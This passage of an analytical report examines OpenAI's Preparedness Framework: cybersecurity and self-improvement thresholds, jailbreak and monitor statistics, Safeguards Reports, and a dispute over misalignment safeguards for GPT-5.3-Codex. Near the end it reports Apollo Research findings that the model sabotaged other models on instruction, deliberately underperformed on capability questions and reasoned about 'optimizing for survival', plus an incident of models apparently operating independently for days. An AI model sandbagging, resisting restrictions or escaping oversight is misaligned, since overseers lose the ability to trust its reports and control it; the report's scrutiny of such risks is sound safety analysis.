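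The High level in the 2023 framework covered abilities that OpenAI has since divided between High and Critical. Suppose a model, with no human help, produces proofs of concept for valuable exploits against three well-defended products. It would have been High in 2023 and would almost certainly be High now, since it automates the discovery of flaws that attackers could use. If it improved until it could produce finished exploits, including the most severe kind, for 30 hardened critical systems, it would be Critical under the 2025 wording. In 2023 it would still have been only High under the zero-day condition, because Critical required exploits for all software.

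Astra appears to be one of the models this change affects. OpenAI's description of its abilities refers to "many well-protected systems", which is enough for the 2025 zero-day condition but not for the 2023 one. Astra might still have been Critical in 2023 for devising novel strategies, but OpenAI doesn't claim this in its summary of why Astra meets the threshold. Under the 2023 definitions, OpenAI could have kept Astra at High.

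AI Lab Watch thought the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high" even after the revision. Mowshowitz worried that High was set too high and that a model might pass quickly from High to Critical. Astra's designation came less than 17 months after the revision, which supports his concern about speed, though it doesn't show that the threshold was low, because a model has to be very dangerous to cross it. The revision also brought the two levels closer together by lowering the bar for Critical more than the bar for High.

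### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Critical line in cybersecurity

OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, though it found that the model could do much of what the zero-day condition describes, so the classification depends heavily on how the undefined words are read.

OpenAI gave Sol large amounts of computing power and several days to look for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Sol found flaws, identified their causes and produced several exploitation primitives, which are the building blocks of an exploit, but did not combine them into a complete working attack. OpenAI attributed this failure mainly to poor judgement about which leads to pursue, and counted the result as evidence for High and against Critical. OpenAI said it ruled out Critical because Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity in any of the software tested in its standard configuration. This implies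 that OpenAI reads "all severity levels" to include the highest, so even many lesser exploits would not meet the Critical threshold.

Outside testers had more success with Sol on other systems. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, describes tests on current commercial and open-source products with their normal defences in place and no planted flaws. Sol met 19 of 197 objectives and found zero-day vulnerabilities in a widely used database system and in up-to-date phones from a major manufacturer. Irregular estimated that an experienced specialist would typically need several days to find and exploit the database flaw.

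The phones and the database were real systems, and the flaws were previously unknown. Whether Sol's exploits bring it close to Critical depends on whether those products are "hardened" and "critical", and whether the exploits are severe and numerous enough. Irregular reported "clear limitations against hardened targets", and Sol met none of the nine objectives in the most difficult group. An attacker would also first need a restricted account on the database or a malicious app on the phone, so these flaws are less dangerous than ones anyone could exploit remotely. On balance the evidence supports OpenAI's decision, but a reader who took "many" to mean a dozen and regarded any fully updated phone as hardened could have argued for the opposite result.

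One of Irregular's cases shows a limit of the term "zero-day". Sol built a working exploit for a flaw that the maintainers had fixed in their source code 55 minutes before the test began. Users would not receive the fix for another four days, so they were as exposed as they would have been to a zero-day exploit. But because the maintainers already knew about the flaw, the exploit doesn't strictly count towards the Critical threshold. A model that could reliably exploit flaws in the hours after maintainers fix them might cause enormous damage without developing a zero-day.

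Irregular's more relevant test for the condition about novel strategies involved 11 long attack scenarios. Sol completed seven at least once but succeeded in only 28% of its attempts on average, and Irregular considers it unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. OpenAI also found that Sol could not conduct autonomous attacks of this kind on hardened targets. The framework sets no minimum success rate and requires only that the model "can" devise and execute such strategies. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, so a low average is weak reassurance unless the attempts are expensive or defenders are likely to notice them. When OpenAI announced the model, it acknowledged that benchmarks can't anticipate every way people might use it or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing it in phases.

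## Where does the line fall for AI self-improvement?

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because of what faster research could lead to, so the High and Critical thresholds both concern how much a model contributes to AI research. A model that helps OpenAI's researchers find bugs in their training code doesn't endanger people directly, unlike one that helps a novice make a pathogen or automates attacks on company networks.

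A model reaches the High threshold if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. This fits poorly with the general definition of High, which is about widening existing routes to severe harm, because it is hard to name a route that such an assistant would widen. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI lists terrorism and cyberattacks as the risks at this level. For self-improvement, it lists a "milestone", a sign that research may be starting to accelerate. OpenAI adds that by then it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security needed for Critical. High is in effect a deadline for that preparation, and OpenAI requires only security controls when a model reaches it.

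Like the 2021 baseline in biology, the 2024 baseline is useful because it counts help that accumulates across models, so a new model can reach High without adding a whole assistant's worth of help to what its predecessor offered. But the threshold measures the effect on OpenAI's own staff, so whether a model reaches it depends on how they work as well as on what the model can do. A model that nobody had yet learned to use well would have little impact, and would fall below High on a literal reading of the threshold.

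AI self-improvement also fits poorly with the five tracking criteria. OpenAI justified tracking it by calling the risk "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable", which leaves out two of the criteria, measurable and severe. It described the acceleration as "hard-to-track" and the consequences as "hard-to-predict". OpenAI's tests for the capability measure skill at research tasks, and how that skill might lead to thousands of deaths is still a matter of argument.

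### What counts as Critical

A model is Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. A model meets this threshold if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" (the leading indicator). It also does so if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" (the lagging indicator).

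OpenAI doesn't say what the research agent must do better than humans, or which humans it must outperform. On a generous reading, such an agent may already exist. After an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, argued that AI research is intellectually far easier than that proof, so models are already intelligent enough to automate all of it. But Wang also listed practical know-how, infrastructure and experiments as remaining gaps, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). A research scientist needs all three, so an agent that proves theorems no person could prove but picks poor experiments is superhuman at only part of the job.

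The indicators don't quite match the definition either. If research sped up fivefold while people still chose every experiment, the model would meet the lagging indicator for Critical without full automation. Fully automated research might also fall short of a fivefold pace if computing power limited the number of experiments, and the model could then meet only the leading indicator.

### One fifth of the 2024 pace

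OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the accelerated pace, which implies that the same improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024. Whether it took that long depends on which announcement or release dates are used. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December but released it only on 16 April 2025, the date Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses for the model.

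| Interval | Length | One fifth |
|---|---|---|
| o1 preview to o3 announcement | 99 days (14.1 weeks) | 2.8 weeks |
| Full o1 release to o3 release | 132 days (18.9 weeks) | 3.8 weeks |
| o1 preview to o3 release | 216 days (30.9 weeks) | 6.2 weeks |

The interval between the full releases comes closest to 20 weeks, although most of it falls in 2025. The threshold could require a new generation every 20 days on a strict reading or every 43 days on a lenient one, so readers could differ by about a factor of two even if they agree on what the models can do.

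The word "generational" is even more open to interpretation. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro four weeks later, on 5 March. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, they score 156.2 and 158.6, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Few people would call that difference generational, but anyone going by version numbers could. To apply the test, OpenAI would have to decide how large an improvement must be to count as generational, because the framework gives no figure.

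### Whether the lagging indicator comes too late

At five times the 2024 pace, three months bring as much progress as 15 months did then, and six months as much as two and a half years. If OpenAI waited for the lagging indicator, its safeguards during development would begin only after that progress. Meanwhile, the models responsible would have been writing code and starting experiments inside the company. With a new generation every four weeks, OpenAI would also have replaced the model that began the run two or three times before it could classify that model as Critical.

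The delay is a particular problem here because the danger OpenAI fears is how fast AI could improve. The lagging indicator makes sense as a backstop in case everyone fails to recognise a superhuman research agent, but it is a poor trigger on its own.

As a partial remedy, OpenAI promises additional safeguards for models it forecasts will reach Critical. A single month of fivefold progress could justify such a forecast. But forecasting requires judgement, and the framework has no separate level for a steady doubling or tripling of the pace, which might already strain oversight.

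### What became of model autonomy

Self-improvement had no category of its own in 2023. OpenAI covered it under "model autonomy", where a model was Critical if it could do any one of the following:

- survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction
- self-exfiltrate, meaning copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, under the security then in place
- conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to double compute efficiency

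Only autonomous research still has a Critical threshold, which is now harder to meet. In 2023, doubling efficiency once would have been enough, but a model must now either be a superhuman scientist or sustain five times the pace of progress for months.

Replication and long-range autonomy are now Research Categories. OpenAI says it may make replication a Tracked Category. For long-range autonomy, it might require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

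The framework no longer has an entry for self-exfiltration. Its replication category includes surviving and resisting shutdown, but only where the model does so without using capabilities from a Tracked Category. A model would probably have to hack its way out of a well-secured company, which would take cybersecurity capabilities, and neither cybersecurity threshold includes escape as a condition. OpenAI lists bypassing its sandboxes among the risks of a High cybersecurity model, so some safeguards would apply. But the ability to copy itself out of OpenAI would no longer be enough to make a model Critical, which looks like a serious omission after the Hugging Face incident.

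### Where OpenAI's models stand

OpenAI measures self-improvement with five tests. It introduced them with GPT-5.6 Sol because one older test had become too easy and another contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. One of the new tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41), which is higher than Sol's score but below the indicative threshold for High.

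In another test, the model has a single AI chip and tries to train a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible. The best human solution cuts the training time by about 72%. Astra did better than Sol on this test too, but OpenAI cautions that success in such a small setup doesn't show that a model can design and run pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for frontier models.

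So in September 2026 the same model was Critical in cybersecurity but, judging by the debugging evidence, below High in self-improvement. This gap is understandable because an exploit either works or doesn't, so a model can keep trying until one does, whereas much of research is deciding what to try.

Other evidence puts OpenAI closer to High. Three days after the system card, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half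 of tasks* (2026), which cites a follow-up report.

Running time measures only activity, since an agent can run all day without producing anything worth keeping. A survey of 101 people in the follow-up report is closer to the wording of the threshold. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team in return for three months' use of frontier agents. If six people with agents are as good as a team of ten, the agents are worth about two thirds of a colleague to each of the six. That is a rough calculation from a hypothetical question, but it isn't far from one good assistant each.

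Full automation is much further off, and the evidence does not show that agents are superhuman research scientists. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities.

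GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, is harder to classify. Researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The September debugging score is for the older model, so it doesn't establish whether the newer one is High. Given how fast these figures are changing, a High model seems close, if GPT-6.2 Astra isn't one already. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It is therefore deliberately working towards a threshold at which its own policy would require it to halt development until it had specified stronger protections.

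### What the fall in pretraining loss shows

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that might seem to put it past the lagging indicator already. They come from its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, who proposes that developers use log-perplexity as a common measure of progress and a basis for shared safety standards. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it is

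L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Loss falls as a model assigns a higher probability to the correct next token. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which, assuming natural logarithms, means it gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 37%. An OpenAI model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

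In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at METR analysed the figures for 13 models. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times. At the new rate, OpenAI would cut loss from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 in about five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

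Seven is more than five, but that doesn't mean OpenAI has met the lagging indicator. Its own example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, and that kind of progress can leave pretraining loss almost unchanged. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from how well its attempts at tasks turn out. A steep loss curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the lagging indicator.

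The ratio also depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, more than METR's slow trend line would produce in three years, so the slow period was an early fall followed by a long plateau. The framework's baseline is 2024, which lies on the plateau, and a comparison with that year alone would mean dividing by a rate close to zero.

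The lagging indicator also requires the model itself to cause the improvement. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used spare computing power. gw treats this as the default explanation without claiming to know that it is right. It fits the plateau well, and Codex's reported help with GPT-6.2 Astra came after the break in the trend.

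gw also infers that five or six months separated the model at the break from GPT-6.2 Astra, and cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. Five months is already longer than the 20 weeks OpenAI implies for 2024. A new generation every four weeks would need overlapping training runs, or gains from reinforcement learning that the loss figures wouldn't register.

Tests of finished models give a smaller speed-up. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in Epoch AI's capability index or in its own. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, so benchmark scores can rise while loss hardly moves. In a separate assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most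 of the acceleration. At 1.9 times the 2024 pace, a 20-week improvement would take about ten and a half weeks, and at 2.8 times it would take about seven. Neither figure is near four weeks, though the comparison is inexact because METR's estimate is relative to Anthropic's earlier pace, not OpenAI's pace in 2024.

Even that smaller acceleration may not come from AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments by a pseudonymous writer, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each show a single speed-up of about two times, at different dates. OpenAI's came in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it, so Anthropic's later one may also reflect the start of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI likewise finds that reasoning models improve roughly two to three times as fast as others. The framework's 2024 example already includes some of that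 faster progress, since o1 and o3 are both reasoning models, and OpenAI would need a fivefold gain on top of it.

The loss figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text from its own codebase, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

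If the figures are broadly right, pretraining at OpenAI is improving quickly again, and Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so loss would give earlier warning of such a change than the lagging indicator. Pachocki proposes that each developer commit not to cross agreed limits, based on loss and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor its models has reached a set milestone. Under such a rule, OpenAI could act on a single new model without waiting through several months of fivefold progress, though it would still need another measure for gains from reinforcement learning.

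## What does reaching High require, and how has OpenAI applied it?

OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model and security controls while it is still developing the model. The deployment safeguards depend on the Tracked Category, and OpenAI lists none for a model that is High only in AI self-improvement.

| High capability in | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
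|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required during development | Required before external deployment | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required during development | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required during development | None listed | None listed |

In cybersecurity, OpenAI also undertakes to help improve policies and tools for defence.

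Security controls start earliest because a model can be stolen before it is released. OpenAI lists the practices it requires for High models. Employees can access only the systems they need for their jobs, and they must use multi-factor authentication. Changes to critical infrastructure should have more than one person's approval, security staff are on call around the clock, and outside auditors check the controls regularly. But OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers the controls should stop, so outsiders can't tell whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service or only ordinary criminals. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Lab Watch post on the 2025 revision, thinks security can't be judged from principles like these. He would have preferred claims that someone could check, such as that skilled testers had tried a particular attack and failed.

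OpenAI requires every High system to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize "the associated risk" before deployment. This rule is hard to apply to self-improvement, because OpenAI names no direct route from High self-improvement to severe harm, which leaves little associated risk for safeguards to reduce. But a model that worked as a good research engineer for every OpenAI researcher would write code that the company uses to train later models. Stein-Perlman wished that internal use of such a model triggered safeguards against misalignment. The omission may matter little in practice, because OpenAI was treating models as High in cybersecurity months before any came close to High in self-improvement, and the cybersecurity duty would cover them. The boundary of that duty is also vague, since OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale".

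### What a Safeguards Report must show

For each safeguard in a Safeguards Report, OpenAI's staff choose how to test it and set an "efficacy threshold", the result it must achieve. The argument that the safeguards close a route to severe harm must rest on one or more of eight kinds of claim.

Three of the claims concern malicious users: that the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal), that monitoring catches offenders in time, and that only trustworthy people have access. The other five concern a misaligned model. Four are based on its values, its obedience to instructions, oversight of its actions and limits on its access, and the fifth is that it can't carry out the harmful task autonomously.

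Some of these claims are much easier to test than others. To check oversight, OpenAI suggests training a hostile agent and measuring how often the monitors catch it. To check limits on access, it suggests letting the model attack a weaker version of the controls. If the model can't break the weaker version, the real controls are probably strong enough.

Nobody has an equally direct test for good values. OpenAI suggests probing the model with difficult situations and looking for misbehaviour in past deployments. Stein-Perlman argues that such tests can't produce strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because it could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurs during testing. He also objects that the framework requires only an unspecified subset of the claims. As written, it would let OpenAI rule out a route to severe harm on evidence of good values alone, although the Safety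 Advisory Group (SAG) could ask for more.

OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments may need few new ones, though it can still vary them by model. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers to Sol and Terra that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer as the model generates it. OpenAI didn't announce these classifiers for Luna, the cheapest of the three models.

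### How much is "sufficiently"?

All of these arguments must show that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI doesn't specify a level of assurance. He points out that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability, so the phrase doesn't set a standard specific to High. In his view, the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". A company eager to release a model could call almost any remaining risk small enough, and nobody could use the text to prove it wrong.

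The case for leaving the standard open is that threats differ. OpenAI plans safeguards "tailored to the specific risks they are intended to address". In biology, one successful attack could kill thousands of people, so even a rare failure matters. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, traces severe harm mainly to long campaigns. A long campaign gives monitors many chances to notice an attacker. A single required refusal rate for both would probably be too low for biology or needlessly high for cybersecurity.

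The 2023 practice of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model came closer to giving a single score. Stein-Perlman agrees with OpenAI that it was inadequate, because safeguards usually work when someone asks a dangerous question directly but may fail against a jailbreak. He also considers misuse fairly low-stakes while OpenAI keeps control of the model, since people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone attempted it on a large scale, and OpenAI could then withdraw access. That is a reason to tolerate some vagueness about misuse, but it applies less to a misaligned model that can act inside OpenAI.

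Tailoring explains why the required numbers should differ between threats, but not why the framework has none. OpenAI's examples include a suitable measure in the effort red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) need for each success. Since staff must set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, some numbers should exist inside the company. If OpenAI published them before running the tests, outsiders could see whether a safeguard had passed, and much of Stein-Perlman's objection would no longer apply.

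GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, shows what safeguards the SAG has accepted as sufficient in cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a monitor that checks conversations as they happen. It also tracks risky behaviour by each account and requires people who often use the most sensitive functions to verify their identity. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and 88.8% of dangerous responses. If it missed prompts and responses independently, only about 2.5% of such attempts would get past both checks (0.222 × 0.112). But a trick that disguises a prompt probably helps to disguise the response, so the true share is likely higher.

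Before the release, red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning jailbreaks that worked on all six of OpenAI's test requests. They found six, or about one per 230 hours of work, and another 14 that worked on at least four of the requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI noticed that more skilled red-teamers found universal jailbreaks faster, so the 230-hour average probably overstates how long a skilled attacker would need.

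The SAG nevertheless found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. OpenAI reasoned that jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that it could quickly fix any that became public, and that its monitoring could still catch people who used them. The monitoring argument is the most important, and it is plausible for an attack that takes weeks. However, about three quarters of the responses that the monitor flagged in the difficult tests were false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms could delay the detection of real attackers, and that someone might split a complex attack into many requests that each look low-risk. Its reasoning also includes no standard for judging whether the remaining risk was small enough.

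The July evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol also leaves it unclear how much risk remains. OpenAI estimated that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to run an automated search for universal jailbreaks. In September, OpenAI reported that Sol itself refused 59% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, so the other layers of safeguards had to handle many of the attacks.

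SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across conversations, which a test of individual prompts may not measure, so the result doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate. But a single failure could do the most damage in biology, and the framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify whether a 66% refusal rate is good enough.

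OpenAI also wants the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks of severe harm", which favours smaller interventions. This instruction is sensible when the group knows how much mitigation is enough, but without a stated level it may encourage members to accept the least disruptive safeguards they can defend.

### Which models OpenAI has treated as High

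OpenAI's main designations from the revision of the framework until July 2026 were as follows. None of these models was High in AI self-improvement.

| Date | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High | Below High |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | Below High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High |
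| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High |

OpenAI had the security company Pattern Labs test o3 on cyberattack challenges. In the April 2025 results, the model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

Three months later, ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that uses a browser and other tools to carry out tasks, was the first system OpenAI deployed as High in biology. For that launch, OpenAI built a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the content is safe to show. OpenAI kept the High designation for GPT-5 and its successors, and later reused the monitor's design for cybersecurity.

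OpenAI's models took longer to reach the cybersecurity threshold. In November 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but still below High, and expected capabilities to keep rising rapidly. It made the same judgement about its next coding model in the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", and OpenAI said in its announcement that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (both quoted in Fortune, 2026).

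The announcement was closer to the evidence. OpenAI found that past cyber incidents of the severe kind had needed three skills, and it used a separate test for each:

- Finding and exploiting advanced flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level hacking puzzles.
- Working consistently. It exploited 90% of the flaws in a set of real web applications, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.
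- Carrying out whole operations. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 of 15.

It was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High, because the tests are easier than real operations. For instance, the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and stop an intruder. OpenAI still treated the model as High because it couldn't rule the capability out.

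An outside test supports the view that the designation was precautionary. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls it "a conservative deployment posture" and reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete most of Irregular's long scenarios at least once. By being cautious in February, OpenAI therefore gained several months to improve its safeguards before the evidence for High became much stronger. During that time, it extended them to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model with protections for High cybersecurity capability.

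In July the doubt was mainly about biology, where OpenAI called its decision on GPT-5.6 precautionary. It applied the same designations and safeguards to new versions of Sol and Luna in August. OpenAI usually says it is "treating" a model as High, which commits it to the safeguards without asserting that the model has crossed the threshold. A High designation is therefore better evidence of which safeguards OpenAI thinks it should apply than of what the model can do.

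### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need safeguards against misalignment?

OpenAI was less cautious about misalignment. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, it wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for High cybersecurity capability, but the safeguards it assessed were against misuse. In a later note, it said it had "recently realized" that its framework could be read as requiring safeguards for internal use of any model with High cybersecurity capability. It said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

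The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and the company's reply five days after the release. OpenAI said the group's interpretation was wrong. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this. The allegation also had legal significance because California now requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

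The dispute is about two neighbouring entries on cybersecurity in the 2025 framework. In the entry on risks, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise OpenAI's control of every other risk. The entry on safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without mentioning long-range autonomy. OpenAI interprets this requirement as applying only to models that also have that capability, while the Midas Project takes it as written.

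OpenAI's reading has some support. Safeguards are supposed to address particular risks, and the only misalignment risk OpenAI lists beside the High cybersecurity threshold depends on long-range autonomy. OpenAI's separate entry on long-range autonomy proposes a misalignment Safeguards Report for autonomous models that are High in any Tracked Category. For cybersecurity, that proposal would be redundant if High models already needed such a report. Long before the dispute, Stein-Perlman, a severe critic of the company, noted that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that the text was unclear.

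Others saw no ambiguity. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the Midas Project's account and reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the wording clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, agreed, and wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updating the plan before the release.

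The plain reading, that every High cybersecurity model needs safeguards against misalignment, fits the rest of the framework better. One way OpenAI can meet this requirement is to show in a Safeguards Report that the model isn't capable of acting autonomously. If only models with long-range autonomy needed the safeguards, OpenAI could never use that option for a High model. The separate entry on autonomy still has a purpose on the plain reading, because it would extend the requirement to biology and self-improvement.

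Showing that a model lacks autonomy takes evidence, and OpenAI had little. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing computer commands. The other evidence was mixed:

- Irregular found persistent weaknesses in long-term planning.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult tasks through tens of hours of analysis.
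- OpenAI itself thought that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

OpenAI's definitions make its position harder to defend. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to take enough actions without human direction to carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack. One way a model can reach High in cybersecurity is by automating whole operations, which is nearly the same ability. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached this level of automation, yet it concluded that the model didn't need the safeguards for long-range autonomy. The mere possibility was enough for OpenAI to act in cybersecurity, but it waited for evidence of autonomy. This inconsistency is more serious than the ambiguous wording, because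 it remains even if OpenAI's reading is correct.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in the system card that GPT-5.3-Codex, when told to sabotage other AI models, did so more successfully than any model Apollo had tested before. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that depend on a model's inability to do harm. It also found that the model sometimes deliberately performed badly on questions about its capabilities, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The model's low scores for autonomy may therefore understate what it can do.

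OpenAI had started monitoring its internally deployed models five months earlier, and the system covered all internal use of Codex with standard software. But the system reviewed actions only after the model had taken them, and OpenAI conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. OpenAI took the results as a sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment, and Apollo found low rates of covert deception, so the practical danger may have been small. Still, if the requirement applied, OpenAI's own account makes it hard to argue that the company had met it.

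OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by revising the framework before the release. Instead, it announced the framework's intended meaning in the safety report for the model that benefited from that interpretation. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model ships. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's comparable policy, has said that such commitments create "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, and nothing shows that OpenAI acted in bad faith. But the pressure is strongest when a capability is hard to test, and OpenAI had no good test for autonomy.

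### Long-range autonomy after the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident in July made it much harder to argue that OpenAI's models lacked autonomy. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were.

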